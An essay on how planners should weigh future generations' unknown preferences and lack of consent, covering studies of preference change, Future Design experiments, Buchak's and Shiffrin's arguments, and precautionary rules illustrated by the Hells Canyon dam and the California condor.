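Whether people in 2150 will love a wild canyon is partly a question of fact. Planners can try to predict what future people will want, or ask someone alive today to represent them. Researchers have tested both approaches, but never over a period close to 125 years.

### Predicting our own tastes

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found in *The End of History Illusion* that people are bad at predicting even their own future preferences, which should be easier to predict than those of strangers who haven't been born. The psychologists recruited most of their 19,000 participants through the website of a French television show about happiness. They asked some people to recall what they had been like ten years earlier and others to predict what they would be like in ten years. They could then compare, for example, what 30-year-olds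 expected of the next decade with what 40-year-olds remembered of the previous one.

In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success. In another study, 7,130 people named their best friend and their favorite music, food, hobby and kind of vacation, and said whether each had changed or would change. In both studies, people expected less change than people ten years older remembered, although the gap was smaller among older people. An experiment with 170 people suggested that this mistake costs people money. On average, they would pay $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, but only $80 to see, within the next week, the band that was their favorite ten years ago.

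Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that nobody had recorded how much these people actually changed, so those looking back might have exaggerated how much they had changed. He also thought the concert comparison was unfair, because fans looking back may already have seen the band several times or disliked its later albums.

Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule out faulty memory by using a panel of 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two sets of answers was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means no change. In the researchers' own sample, agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People therefore seem to have remembered roughly how much they had changed but predicted too little change. However, the panel took a different personality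 test, and the researchers did not check memories of values this way, though values matter more to a planner at Hells Canyon.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another problem, which the science writer David Berreby reported. If each of someone's five favorites has a 30% chance of changing, she can sensibly predict that each one will stay the same, even though there is an 83% chance that at least one will change. But Quoidbach and colleagues had also asked 1,163 people how much they would change overall, without asking for details, and these people too expected less change than others remembered. That answers much of Ellenberg's objection, though it again relies on memory.

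Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used a survey that followed 2,390 Americans for about 18 years to compare how satisfied people expected to be with their lives in ten years with how satisfied they were when interviewers returned. About 38% predicted the right amount of change, 26% expected too much and 36% too little. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analyzed 3,909 people from the same survey and reached the opposite conclusion, that individuals changed more than they had expected, even though their ups and downs canceled out in the average. Harris and Busseri defended their reading in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020).

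A planner cares mainly about how much people value the canyon on average, so individual changes that cancel out give her no reason to revise her estimate. If half the population comes to love wild rivers and the other half loses interest by the same amount, the canyon's total value stays the same.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) tracked values in 155 American students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. People expected to change less than they did, and expected to improve. Those whose scores fell on a personality test scored from 0 to 100, by 12 points on average, had predicted a rise of nearly 4. A planner with the same optimism may imagine future people as improved versions of herself.

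Some of the apparent change is probably noise, because people who answer a questionnaire twice give slightly different answers even if nothing about them has changed. A ten-item personality test was the only measure that didn't fit the general pattern, and it was also more consistent than the five-item test when people repeated it after two weeks.

Economists have a formula for the tendency to expect present tastes to last. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, who called it projection bias in 2003, wrote it in its simplest form as

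predicted value = (1 − α) × future value + α × present value

An α of 0 means perfect foresight, and an α of 1 means expecting no change. Suppose the canyon is worth 30 a year to people now and will be worth 50 to their descendants. Someone with an α of 0.4 predicts 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42, which is 8 too low. But if its value will fall to 10, she predicts 18, which is 8 too high. Projection bias alone therefore doesn't justify adding a margin in the canyon's favor, because an analyst who doesn't know how tastes will change can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimate.

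She may not know how large a correction to make either. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura compared about 5,000 middle-aged people in Japan and the United States and found that the two cultures differed in how prone they were to the end of history illusion.

### How values have changed over decades

How one person's preferences change over a decade is a poor guide to how a society's preferences change over a century, as one population replaces another. Polls that repeat the same question for decades provide better evidence. In Gallup's polls, approval of marriage between black and white Americans rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Opinion on abortion changed much less. About half of Americans said in both 1975 and 2021 that it should be legal only in certain circumstances.

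Gallup has also asked Americans whether protecting the environment should come first even if it slows economic growth, a question close to the one at Hells Canyon. About 70% put the environment first in 1990, 36% in 2011 and 65% in 2019. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2011 would have wrongly predicted that support would keep falling. The low point followed a deep recession, so people may have been reacting to hard times rather than changing what they cared about.

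These records show that some values change a lot while others hardly change, but they provide no reliable way to predict which will change. A forecaster could use them to set a plausible range for 2150, but would have much more trouble estimating the average within that range, which an expected-value calculation requires.

### Speaking for later generations

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed a different approach, called Future Design, in which living people play the part of future people. *The Promise of Future Design*, from the School of International Futures, describes these "imaginary future persons" as proxies for people who cannot state their own preferences.

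In 2014, researchers in Kochi, Japan, used a game to test whether having someone speak for future generations changes a group's choices. Students played in groups of three, with each group representing one generation in a chain. Each group chose between a larger and a smaller sum of money, and taking the larger sum reduced what every later group could get. In some chains, the researchers told one member of each group to speak for the later groups. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of the groups with such a representative took the smaller sum, compared with 28% of the groups without one.

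The experiment was small, with 25 groups in the first condition and 35 in the second. These groups belonged to only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the choices were not independent. The representatives were also students following their professors' instructions, so they may have been unusually obedient.

In Bangladeshi cities, having a representative of future people didn't help. In *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023) suggest that this was because only 20% of the city dwellers were prosocial (inclined to share fairly), compared with about 60% of the Kochi students. In a new experiment in Dhaka, they asked all three members of each group to imagine being the next generation and discuss what they would request, before choosing as themselves. Most groups then took the sustainable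 sum. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) used the same method with people who decided alone. Kuo and colleagues report that the method made these people 15.8% more likely to choose sustainably.

Kuo and colleagues tested the idea by surveying 950 people in Taiwan about carbon taxes. They randomly assigned about half of them to imagine a trip to 2050, write down what they found there, and then compare policies as representatives of future generations. The exercise raised the chance of choosing a carbon tax over no tax by 11 to 13 percentage points for each of four versions of the tax. However, nobody had to pay anything, and in another experiment that Kuo and colleagues cite, a similar exercise had no effect on how much people would donate to environmental groups.

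In the game, everyone knows that later groups want money. A representative at Hells Canyon would have to guess what future people want. The people in Taiwan wrote their own descriptions of 2050 and then spoke for the inhabitants they had imagined. Representatives will probably imagine descendants who share their own values, so someone who loves wild rivers and someone who values cheap power will disagree about whether those descendants would want the dam.

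The game doesn't support a required ratio above 1 either. In the Dhaka version, if the first of six groups takes the larger sum, it gains 300 points and each of the other five loses 300. The total loss is five times the gain, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis already rules out that choice. A representative makes people more likely to give later losses the weight that a ratio of 1 requires. If an analyst has already counted those losses in full, a representative's plea is no reason to require a higher ratio.

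### Binding votes

A generation can also protect the next one by restraining its own most selfish members. Oliver Hauser and colleagues studied this in 2014 with the intergenerational goods game, in which a group draws on a resource that later groups will need. According to a summary by Shahrier and colleagues, a few people who took too much were enough to ruin the resource when everyone chose individually, but it could survive when the group voted and everyone took the median amount.

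Suppose five people share a pool of 100 units, and it refills for the next group only if they take 50 or less. Three of them want 10 each and two want 20. If they choose individually, they take 70 and the next group gets nothing. If all five have to take the median of their votes, they take 10 each and the pool refills. The pool doesn't refill if the vote binds only the three who want 10, because the total is still 70. It also doesn't refill if a third person wants 20, because the median is then 20.

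Voting therefore protects the next group only when most voters already want to protect it, and it doesn't show what that group would want. In the version of the game in *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, the "next generation" was four people who came to the laboratory about a week later and also wanted money.

Self-interest can also lead people to consider future generations. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) found that players cooperated more with the next generation if they had a 50% chance of passing the resource on to themselves. People making decisions about 2150 have no such stake, and even in the study the effect disappeared when players were listening to recordings of people chatting.

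### Commissioners and courts

A few governments have given future generations an official advocate. A 2015 Welsh law created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review the decisions of public bodies and make recommendations but cannot veto anything. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway around Newport that would have crossed the wetlands of the Gwent Levels. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road even though a planning inspector had recommended it. He cited its cost as well as the environmental damage, so the case is weak evidence that the commissioner changed the outcome.

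Germany offers clearer evidence. In 2021 its Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too many of the emissions cuts until after 2030, which threatened the future freedom of the people who would have to make them. Parliament then raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut in emissions to 65%. However, the people who won the case were alive and could tell the court what they wanted.

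Such offices can also be short-lived. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and left the post empty after 2006. Because the present generation can dismiss these advocates, they give future people less bargaining power than living opponents of a dam have. A commissioner also knows no more than anyone else about the preferences of people in 2150.

### Which part of the margin could a forecast remove?

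In the original two-period canyon example, a planner who waits to learn the canyon's value can expect a total of 105. If she had a perfect forecast today, she would preserve a valuable canyon, for 30 + 100 = 130, and dam a worthless one immediately, for 50 + 50 = 100. The average is 115, so the forecast is worth 10 to her. A forecast that is right 80% of the time is worth 5 if she can still learn the truth by waiting.

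With a perfect forecast, the planner has nothing left to learn, so the part of the required ratio that comes from quasi-option value disappears. The dam can still become harder to justify. Before the forecast, it had to bring 106.7 in total, a ratio of 1.33. If the forecaster reports that later people will treasure the canyon, the ratio falls to 1, but the dam has to bring 130 because the loss is larger than she had thought.

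Other reasons for a margin of caution would remain even if future preferences could be forecast perfectly. If people in 2150 who love the canyon would accept no payment for its loss, knowing that in advance doesn't give them a substitute. And if consent is a moral requirement, predicting that people will approve is not the same as having their consent.

Future people's preferences may even depend on the decision. A forecaster might correctly predict that people will prefer whichever they grow up beside, a reservoir or a wild river. The planner could not use this prediction to choose between the two.

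## Does the lack of consent demand more than a positive expected balance?

A surgeon who operates on a sleeping patient without asking has wronged her, even if the operation succeeds and she would have agreed to it. If the same is true of choices that bind later generations, a positive expected balance may not be enough to justify them. Two philosophers have made arguments that bear on this, Seana Shiffrin about harming people without their consent and Lara Buchak about taking risks on their behalf.

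### Gold from the sky

In a 1999 article on lawsuits by people who claim they should never have been born, Shiffrin imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island but cannot communicate with them. He flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. He tries to avoid hitting anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The man keeps the gold and may well be better off overall. Shiffrin still thinks the donor has wronged him and owes him something for the broken arm.

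She compares this with a rescue. A rescuer may break an unconscious woman's arm if that is the only way to save her from something worse. But a surgeon may not break her arm to give her a better memory, however useful she would find it. In Shiffrin's view, we may harm people without their consent to spare them a greater harm, but not merely to give them a benefit.

Under this rule, the required ratio of gain to harm depends on the kind of gain. A ratio close to 1 is enough if the gain consists of preventing harm, but no ratio is high enough if it is a pure benefit. Most people would think $5 million far outweighs a broken arm, yet the rule still forbids breaking someone's arm without consent to give them the money. Shiffrin was writing about having children, who cannot agree in advance to the burdens of being alive. She concludes that having them is morally more hazardous than people assume,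 but not that it is always wrong.

Her rule is harder to apply to a dam, because the same turbines power hospitals, which prevent harm, and neon signs, which don't. The dam's $90 million outweighs an expected loss of $60 million if an analyst counts it as harm prevented, but no amount would be enough if it counts as a benefit. I can't see how anyone could base a usable threshold on that distinction without a much better account of where it lies.

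The loss must also be a harm in Shiffrin's sense, such as pain, injury or disability. A leak from buried nuclear waste would inflict all of these on people in 2150. Someone who grows up beside a reservoir and never sees the wild canyon it flooded has missed something good, but it isn't obvious that anyone has harmed her in this sense. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to avoid leaving toxic waste than to preserve landscapes.

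The donor could also have flown home and harmed nobody, but governments rarely have that option. At Hells Canyon, the alternative to the dam was more power from thermal plants, whose smoke also harms people who never agreed to it. If every option harms people without their consent, the planner has to compare harms, and the required ratio moves back toward 1. She can resist this conclusion by giving more weight to harm she causes than to harm she allows, but that weighting needs a separate argument.

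The dam is worse than the gold in one respect. The man with the broken arm at least received $5 million, whereas the first generation of electricity customers would collect much of the dam's gains and later people would bear much of the loss. A fund for later people would make the cases more alike. It would give them the kind of compensation that Shiffrin thinks the donor owes the man, but they still would not have consented to the dam.

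### Choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, describes an acquaintance who has hurt his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave him in moderate pain with a spasm and mild pain with a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks a reasonable person could choose either treatment for himself. But she thinks someone choosing for the acquaintance, without knowing how he feels about risk, should choose ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

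She generalizes this into a Risk Principle. When we decide for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should choose as the most risk-avoidant reasonable person would.

Buchak treats unknown tastes differently from unknown attitudes to risk. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, that can be a reason to buy chocolate for a stranger. But if most people would accept a gamble and a sizable minority would refuse it, she thinks the majority's view is not reason enough to gamble on a stranger's behalf. So although Beltratti and colleagues found that greater and lesser appreciation cancel out across possible tastes, the same does not follow for attitudes to risk.

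Buchak's decision rule, risk-weighted expected utility, gives worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. To calculate ordinary expected utility, one can start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance p of getting it. She multiplies by r(p) instead, where r is the person's risk function. Impossible improvements still get a weight of 0 and certain ones a weight of 1, but if r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

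In one of her examples, a worker chooses between a dull job worth 4 and a start-up with a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, just enough to justify leaving. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the worker counts the 1 she is sure of, then an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 and a 1% chance of another 1. That gives 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, which is less than 4, so she stays.

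Now take a choice with an even chance of gaining G or losing L, where refusing it changes nothing. Its value is

−L + r(½) × (G + L)

This is at least zero only if

G/L ≥ (1 − r(½))/r(½)

With r(p) = p², r(½) is ¼, so the gain must be at least three times the loss. According to Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak suggested in 2019 that a reasonable person could be more cautious than this, caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, but not much more than that. In that case r(½) is 1/6, and the gain must be at least five times the loss. G and L are amounts of wellbeing, so this margin is in addition to any allowance for money mattering less to people who have more of it.

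The margin also depends on p, the chance of the gain. If r(p) = p², expected gains must be at least (1 + p)/p times expected losses.

| Chance of the gain | Smallest gain worth risking a loss of 1, by expected utility | Smallest gain with r(p) = p² | Required ratio of expected gain to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 9 | 99 | 11 |

### Is the dam the gamble, or is the canyon?

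The three-to-one example assumes that people know how well off they will be if nobody takes the gamble. The planner at Hells Canyon doesn't know this. Suppose again that later people are equally likely to value the canyon at 20 or 100, this time in units of wellbeing. A planner who uses expected utility would build the dam only if it brought at least 60. A risk-avoidant planner first has to decide which of these possible people would be worse off.

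One possibility is that everybody is equally well off while the canyon is wild, and those who love it suffer more when they lose it. Building the dam is then the gamble, because the loss may be 20 or 100. With r(p) = p², the planner counts the loss as 100 − 0.25 × 80 = 80. The dam must therefore bring a benefit of 80, about 1.33 times the expected loss of 60. With Buchak's near-limit of r(½) = 1/6, the ratio is about 1.44. A dam that brings 90 passes under both weightings.

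The other possibility is that everybody would be equally well off without the canyon, and the canyon adds 20 or 100 to their wellbeing. This makes the canyon the gamble and the dam the safe choice. The planner values the canyon at only 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 40, so the required ratio falls to 0.67.

The choice of baseline also affects the case for waiting. In the original two-period example, waiting to learn the canyon's value was worth 105 on average, against 100 for building at once. If the canyon is the risky option, waiting brings either 130 or 80, which a planner with r(p) = p² values at 92.5. Since this is less than 100, her risk aversion leads her to build at once, even though building is irreversible.

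Choosing between these baselines requires the planner to compare the wellbeing of people with different tastes, as Ayong Le Kama and Schubert's formula did. Shiffrin's argument requires a similar judgment, because a planner has to know how well off people ought to be before she can say whether a dam harms them or only denies them a benefit.

### From caution to extinction

*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) applies Buchak's rule to the survival of humanity. Its target is longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most when we choose what to do today. Longtermists often argue for reducing the risk of extinction because so many people could live happily later. Pettigrew points out that they could also live miserably. He simplifies the future to four possibilities and measures their value in units equal to one year of extraordinarily pleasant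 human life.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | Nearly all the rest |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in a thousand |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion |

A donor can do nothing or support one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the long happy future by 3 in 10 billion. But it may secure a long future without making it happy, so it also raises the chance of the long miserable one by 1 in 10 billion. The Quiet End Foundation works toward a painless end to humanity and lowers the chance of each future by 2 in 10 billion.

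The Happy Future Fund is the best choice by expected utility. With the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, the Quiet End Foundation is best, doing nothing is second, and the Happy Future Fund is worst. This function is less cautious than r(p) = p², and at even odds it requires a gain only about 1.8 times the loss.

Mild caution has such a large effect because the best future is so unlikely. Its chance starts at one in a million, and at that level a small increase counts for only a thousandth as much as an equal increase in the chance of the worst future. To justify giving to the Happy Future Fund, the donor would need it to add a thousand units of chance to the best future for each unit it adds to the worst, and it adds only three. Pettigrew calls his probabilities speculative, and the result depends heavily on them. If the long happy future had a chance above about 36% and his other assumptions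 stayed the same, the Happy Future Fund would again be the best choice.

So far the argument applies only to cautious donors. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew describes eight climbers roped together on a mountain. The next stretch is dangerous and nearly impossible to climb back down, a fall would injure them all, and the leader has no time to consult the others. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and he infers that anyone choosing for a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members when someone may be harmed.

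His version is weaker than Buchak's. He doesn't think a one-in-a-million chance that somebody would refuse a gamble should rule it out, and he would let a government build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider them too dangerous. But most people today seem to dislike risk, and he expects that to continue. If so, even a bold donor may have to choose for future people as a cautious one would, and support the Quiet End Foundation.

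Pettigrew offers this argument as a challenge to longtermists, whose own arguments have nearly the same form. He says he has not found the mistake in it but hopes there is one.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that somebody who fears a long miserable future should work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. A given reduction in that risk is better if it makes a good future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction painlessly. The realistic means include war and runaway climate change, which could make a miserable future more likely.

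I find this reply to the practical conclusion convincing, but it doesn't refute the decision rule. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also give an example that makes the rule look less cautious than its name suggests. They imagine two planets whose civilizations have a 30% chance of all becoming dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance of all becoming utopias, worth 100 each. With r(p) = p², neither civilization is worth the risk. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology with an even chance of letting it prevent civilization on the other planet as well. Under this rule, extinction now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, so taking the irreversible step at once is better, even though waiting might prevent a second gamble that is also not worth taking under the rule.

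### Caution on behalf of a group

Buchak states her principle for one person choosing for another, but a dam affects many people in different ways. Mogensen gives an example with two people who both have the risk function p². They can have 5 units of wellbeing each, or let a coin decide which of them gets 11 and which gets nothing. The coin toss is worth only 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 to each, so both would refuse it. But it is certain to raise their total wellbeing from 10 to 11, so a planner who applies the cautious rule to the total sees no risk and tosses the coin.

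Mogensen argues that anyone who wants to respect these two people's attitudes has to side with them. Pettigrew applies the group's combined attitude to total wellbeing, so he cannot justify his conclusion by appealing to respect for their attitudes. The difference would also matter for a dam. Even if planners knew its overall effect exactly, it could fail the three-to-one test because nobody knew who would bear the losses.

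Buchak also uses her principle to argue about fairness. She imagines people choosing social arrangements from behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know who they will be. If they are cautious, they will give extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, illustrates this with two people, giving the worse-off one a weight of ¾ and the better-off one ¼, which is three to one again. He then asks how a planner should use such weights when she is also unsure what will happen, and he finds a problem with each method:

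- She can weight the people within each possible outcome and then allow for risk. This can lead her to reject a policy that everybody affected would prefer.
- She can work out each person's prospects and then weight the people. This can lead her to choose a policy that produces a worse distribution whatever happens.
- She can treat not knowing what will happen and not knowing who she will be as one big gamble, which Nebel thinks Buchak's veil requires. This can lead to both mistakes.

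In Nebel's example of a worse distribution, one policy gives Cat 24 and Dan 32 in one state of the world, and Cat 56 and Dan 32 in the other. A rival policy gives Cat 32 and Dan 28 in the first state, and Cat 60 and Dan 32 in the second. The rival is better in both states, but a planner who works out each person's prospects first rejects it because Dan's prospects look poor next to Cat's.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question the cautious default. If planners refuse a good gamble, people who would have accepted it lose out. They see no principled reason to give complaints that a planner was too bold more weight than complaints that she was too timid. In their view, a duty to avoid significant risks of harm without consent would explain the climbers' case more naturally. It would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a consenting patient without knowing the patient's general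 attitude to risk. They don't claim that this duty exists, but if it does, the case for a margin depends on harm and consent, as Shiffrin's does, and Buchak's formula no longer determines how large the margin should be.

### The non-identity problem

A dam changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. After several generations, most of the people living near the reservoir would never have been born if the canyon had stayed wild. So if their lives are worth living, the dam has not made them worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

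Shiffrin's argument holds up fairly well against the non-identity problem, because she does not define harm as leaving someone worse off than she would have been. On her account, a painful illness harms a person even if she could not have existed without it. But nearly everybody suffers some pain or illness, so by this standard people impose harm without consent whenever they have children. Such harm will occur whether or not the planner builds the dam, so the argument supports preserving the canyon only if the dam would lead to more of it.

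Buchak's argument faces another problem, because the choice can also change people's attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her twenties or a different child in her thirties. The earlier child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. The principle implies that whichever child she has, she should have had the other, because the earlier child's attitude to risk favors the certain outcome and the later child's favors the gamble.

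A parent could judge each option by the attitude to risk of the child it would produce. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that she should then raise a child in a slightly less pleasant place if living there would make the child bolder, because a bolder person would value the same uncertain life more highly.

Mogensen argues that a person's prospects may be undefined. To apply someone's attitude to risk, a planner needs to know how well off that person would be in every possible outcome. If the person never exists in some outcomes, Mogensen says, they have no level of wellbeing there, not even zero. Some philosophers do use zero, which would make the calculation possible, but he finds that not credible. The planner could count only people who are certain to exist, but that would leave out almost everyone in 2150.

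Mogensen also tests a more complicated method. It values each possible population by its members' prospects if it exists, then adjusts for the risk about which population will exist. In his example, two gambles are identical except that one adds a person with a life worth living in one outcome. The method gives the gamble with the extra person a lower value, 4.55 compared with 6.67. He knows of no principle that respects people's attitudes when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable answers when it varies.

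Buchak's default could therefore apply to a dam's effects on children who are already alive, but it is a poor guide to the effects on their great-grandchildren. A planner can still say that a future with less misery or more wild places is better, whoever lives in it. That is a reason to count later losses in full, at a required ratio of 1. She can't justify a higher ratio by appealing to respect for the attitudes of particular people when her choice determines who those people are.

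### What would the generations agree to?

Since planners can't obtain actual consent, they might ask what all generations would agree to behind a veil of ignorance. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, point out that the non-identity problem also arises here, because nobody can take part in an agreement that would prevent her from existing. If the first generation may choose to save nothing and have no descendants, its members can infer that they must be the first, and they have a selfish reason to make that choice.

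Gustafsson and Mogensen solve this by supposing that the parties treat their agreement as evidence of the rules that all generations follow, including earlier ones, and do not think it causes anything. Someone who may have been born late would like to find out that her ancestors saved, so even a selfish person has a reason to agree to saving.

How much the parties would save depends on how they allow for people who may never exist. Suppose the first generation can enjoy 5 units of wellbeing. If it saves instead, it gets only 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation of the same size will exist and enjoy 13. If the parties give equal weight to each generation's prospects, assuming that it exists, saving is worth (1 + 13)/2 = 7. If they treat the three possible positions as equally likely, it is worth (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5. If they take the average wellbeing within each outcome and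 then average across outcomes, it is worth (7 + 1)/2 = 4. Saving is therefore better than not saving on the first method, equal on the second and worse on the third.

Gustafsson and Mogensen defend the calculation that gives 4, because over a series of choices the other calculations can lead to a plan that leaves everyone worse off whatever happens. The calculation they defend maximizes expected average wellbeing and adds no margin for caution.

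They mention that the parties could use Buchak's rule instead but set it aside, noting Nebel's objections and the rule's difficulties with sequences of choices. In this case the rule would make the parties less willing to save, so a cautious agreement between generations could leave later people with less. If the first generation saves, a person behind the veil has a one-in-four chance of belonging to the second, and r(p) = p² gives that chance a weight of only one in sixteen. The second generation would then have to enjoy 65 units, rather than 17, for saving to be as good as not saving.

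### What irreversibility adds

Shiffrin's and Buchak's arguments concern imposed risk in general, and the harms in their examples, a broken arm and pain from the wrong treatment, are temporary. If the lack of consent justifies a margin, it also justifies one for risks of temporary harm.

Irreversibility can make the possible loss larger. Suppose a dam is equally likely to bring a net gain or a net loss of 1 a year for ten years, with no discounting. If people can remove it at no cost after a bad first year, they risk losing 1 to gain 10, and the dam passes the three-to-one test. If they cannot remove it, they risk losing 10 to gain 10, and it fails. The test is the same in both cases, so the extra caution comes entirely from the size of the loss.

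Irreversibility also removes the chance to ask people later. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient decides for her only until she wakes up. A dam that people could easily remove would be similarly provisional, because those born after its construction could keep it or take it down. They would have a say, though they would not have consented in advance. When two options are otherwise equally good, this is a reason to choose the one that later people can undo, even if they will know no more than the planner does today. Neither Shiffrin's argument nor Buchak's includes a numerical weight for this reason.

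## Which precautionary rules have been proposed, and do they give a usable threshold?

Governments have to decide what to do about endangered species and untested chemicals even though nobody has settled how much consent or future learning should count. Economists, lawyers and diplomats have therefore drawn up rules for these decisions. Officials can use such a rule only if it specifies when it applies, how large a gain overrides it, and which side has to prove its case.

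The California condor is a good test case for precautionary rules. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, reports that only about 50 condors were left and that their last major nesting area looked promising for oil and gas, but exploration there would almost certainly have killed off the species. Suppose the oil would be worth $300 million after all costs. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that losing the condor will cost later people $10 billion, because they will need a drug that only the condor could have provided, and that otherwise its loss will cost nothing. The expected loss is then $200 million. The gain is 1.5 times as large, so the drilling passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

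### Preserve unless it costs too much

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard in 1952. He argued that every species has a critical zone in which saving it becomes impossible or extremely expensive, and that governments should keep species out of that zone. He thought this would usually be cheap if they acted in time. They acted late to save the California condor, and by 1987 only 27 birds were left, all in captivity.

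The best-known form of the safe minimum standard comes from Bishop's *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), which says to avoid extinction unless the social costs are "unacceptably large". The threat of extinction triggers the rule. In practice, an oil company whose drilling threatens a species, for example, has to show that leaving the oil in the ground would cost too much. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, attribute the rule's appeal to a wish to put safety first where losses could be large.

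Officials who follow this rule don't have to estimate what the condor will be worth, which Bishop thought nobody could do. Some American states had paid people to kill horseshoe crabs as pests before medical researchers found that the crabs were useful for detecting bacterial toxins. Scientists had tested only about 2% of flowering plants for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine.

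The threshold is therefore a limit on cost rather than a ratio of gains to losses. Giving up $300 million would have cost each American about $1.40 in 1977, which sounds acceptable. If the whole cost fell on a county of 100,000 people, each would lose $3,000. But the chance that the condor will prove valuable does not affect the limit. If that chance were 0.02% instead of 2%, the expected loss would be only $2 million, and officials who still refused to allow drilling would be requiring gains of more than 150 times the expected loss.

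### The Rio Declaration

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". As worded in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against such threats.

Under Principle 15, if biologists disagreed about whether drilling would drive the condors away, the oil company could not insist that the government do nothing until they agreed. But the company could accept that the condor would die out and argue that the oil is worth more. Principle 15 does not rule out that argument, so the required ratio can still be 1.

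What Principle 15 requires depends largely on what "cost-effective" means. Economists usually call a measure cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a given goal, but Principle 15 doesn't set a goal. If the company could reach the same oil from outside the nesting area for an extra $20 million, officials would have a good case for requiring that. Principle 15 is much less useful for deciding whether to give up the whole $300 million.

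In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The threatened harm does not have to be serious or irreversible, and the statement sets no limit on how much the precautions can cost. Read literally, it would block the drilling however much the oil was worth.

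### Sunstein's two principles

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. In the condor's case, they could keep the drillers out while biologists study the bird.

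Suppose a ten-year study would show for certain whether the condor is valuable, but the delay would lower the value of the oil from $300 million to $250 million. Waiting is then worth 0.02 × 10,000 + 0.98 × 250 = $445 million, compared with $300 million for drilling at once. If the study has only a 20% chance of detecting the condor's value, should it have any, waiting is worth $289 million. The study needs about a 26% chance of success to justify the delay.

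Regulators can therefore calculate the option's price only if they have the information whose absence triggers the principle. They may also never know when to stop waiting. A ten-year study that finds no use for the condor doesn't prove that it has none, as the horseshoe crab shows. A regulator who kept extending the study would preserve the condor permanently without having justified doing so.

The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst-case scenario when it would be a catastrophe. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein gives three reasons for it:

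- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
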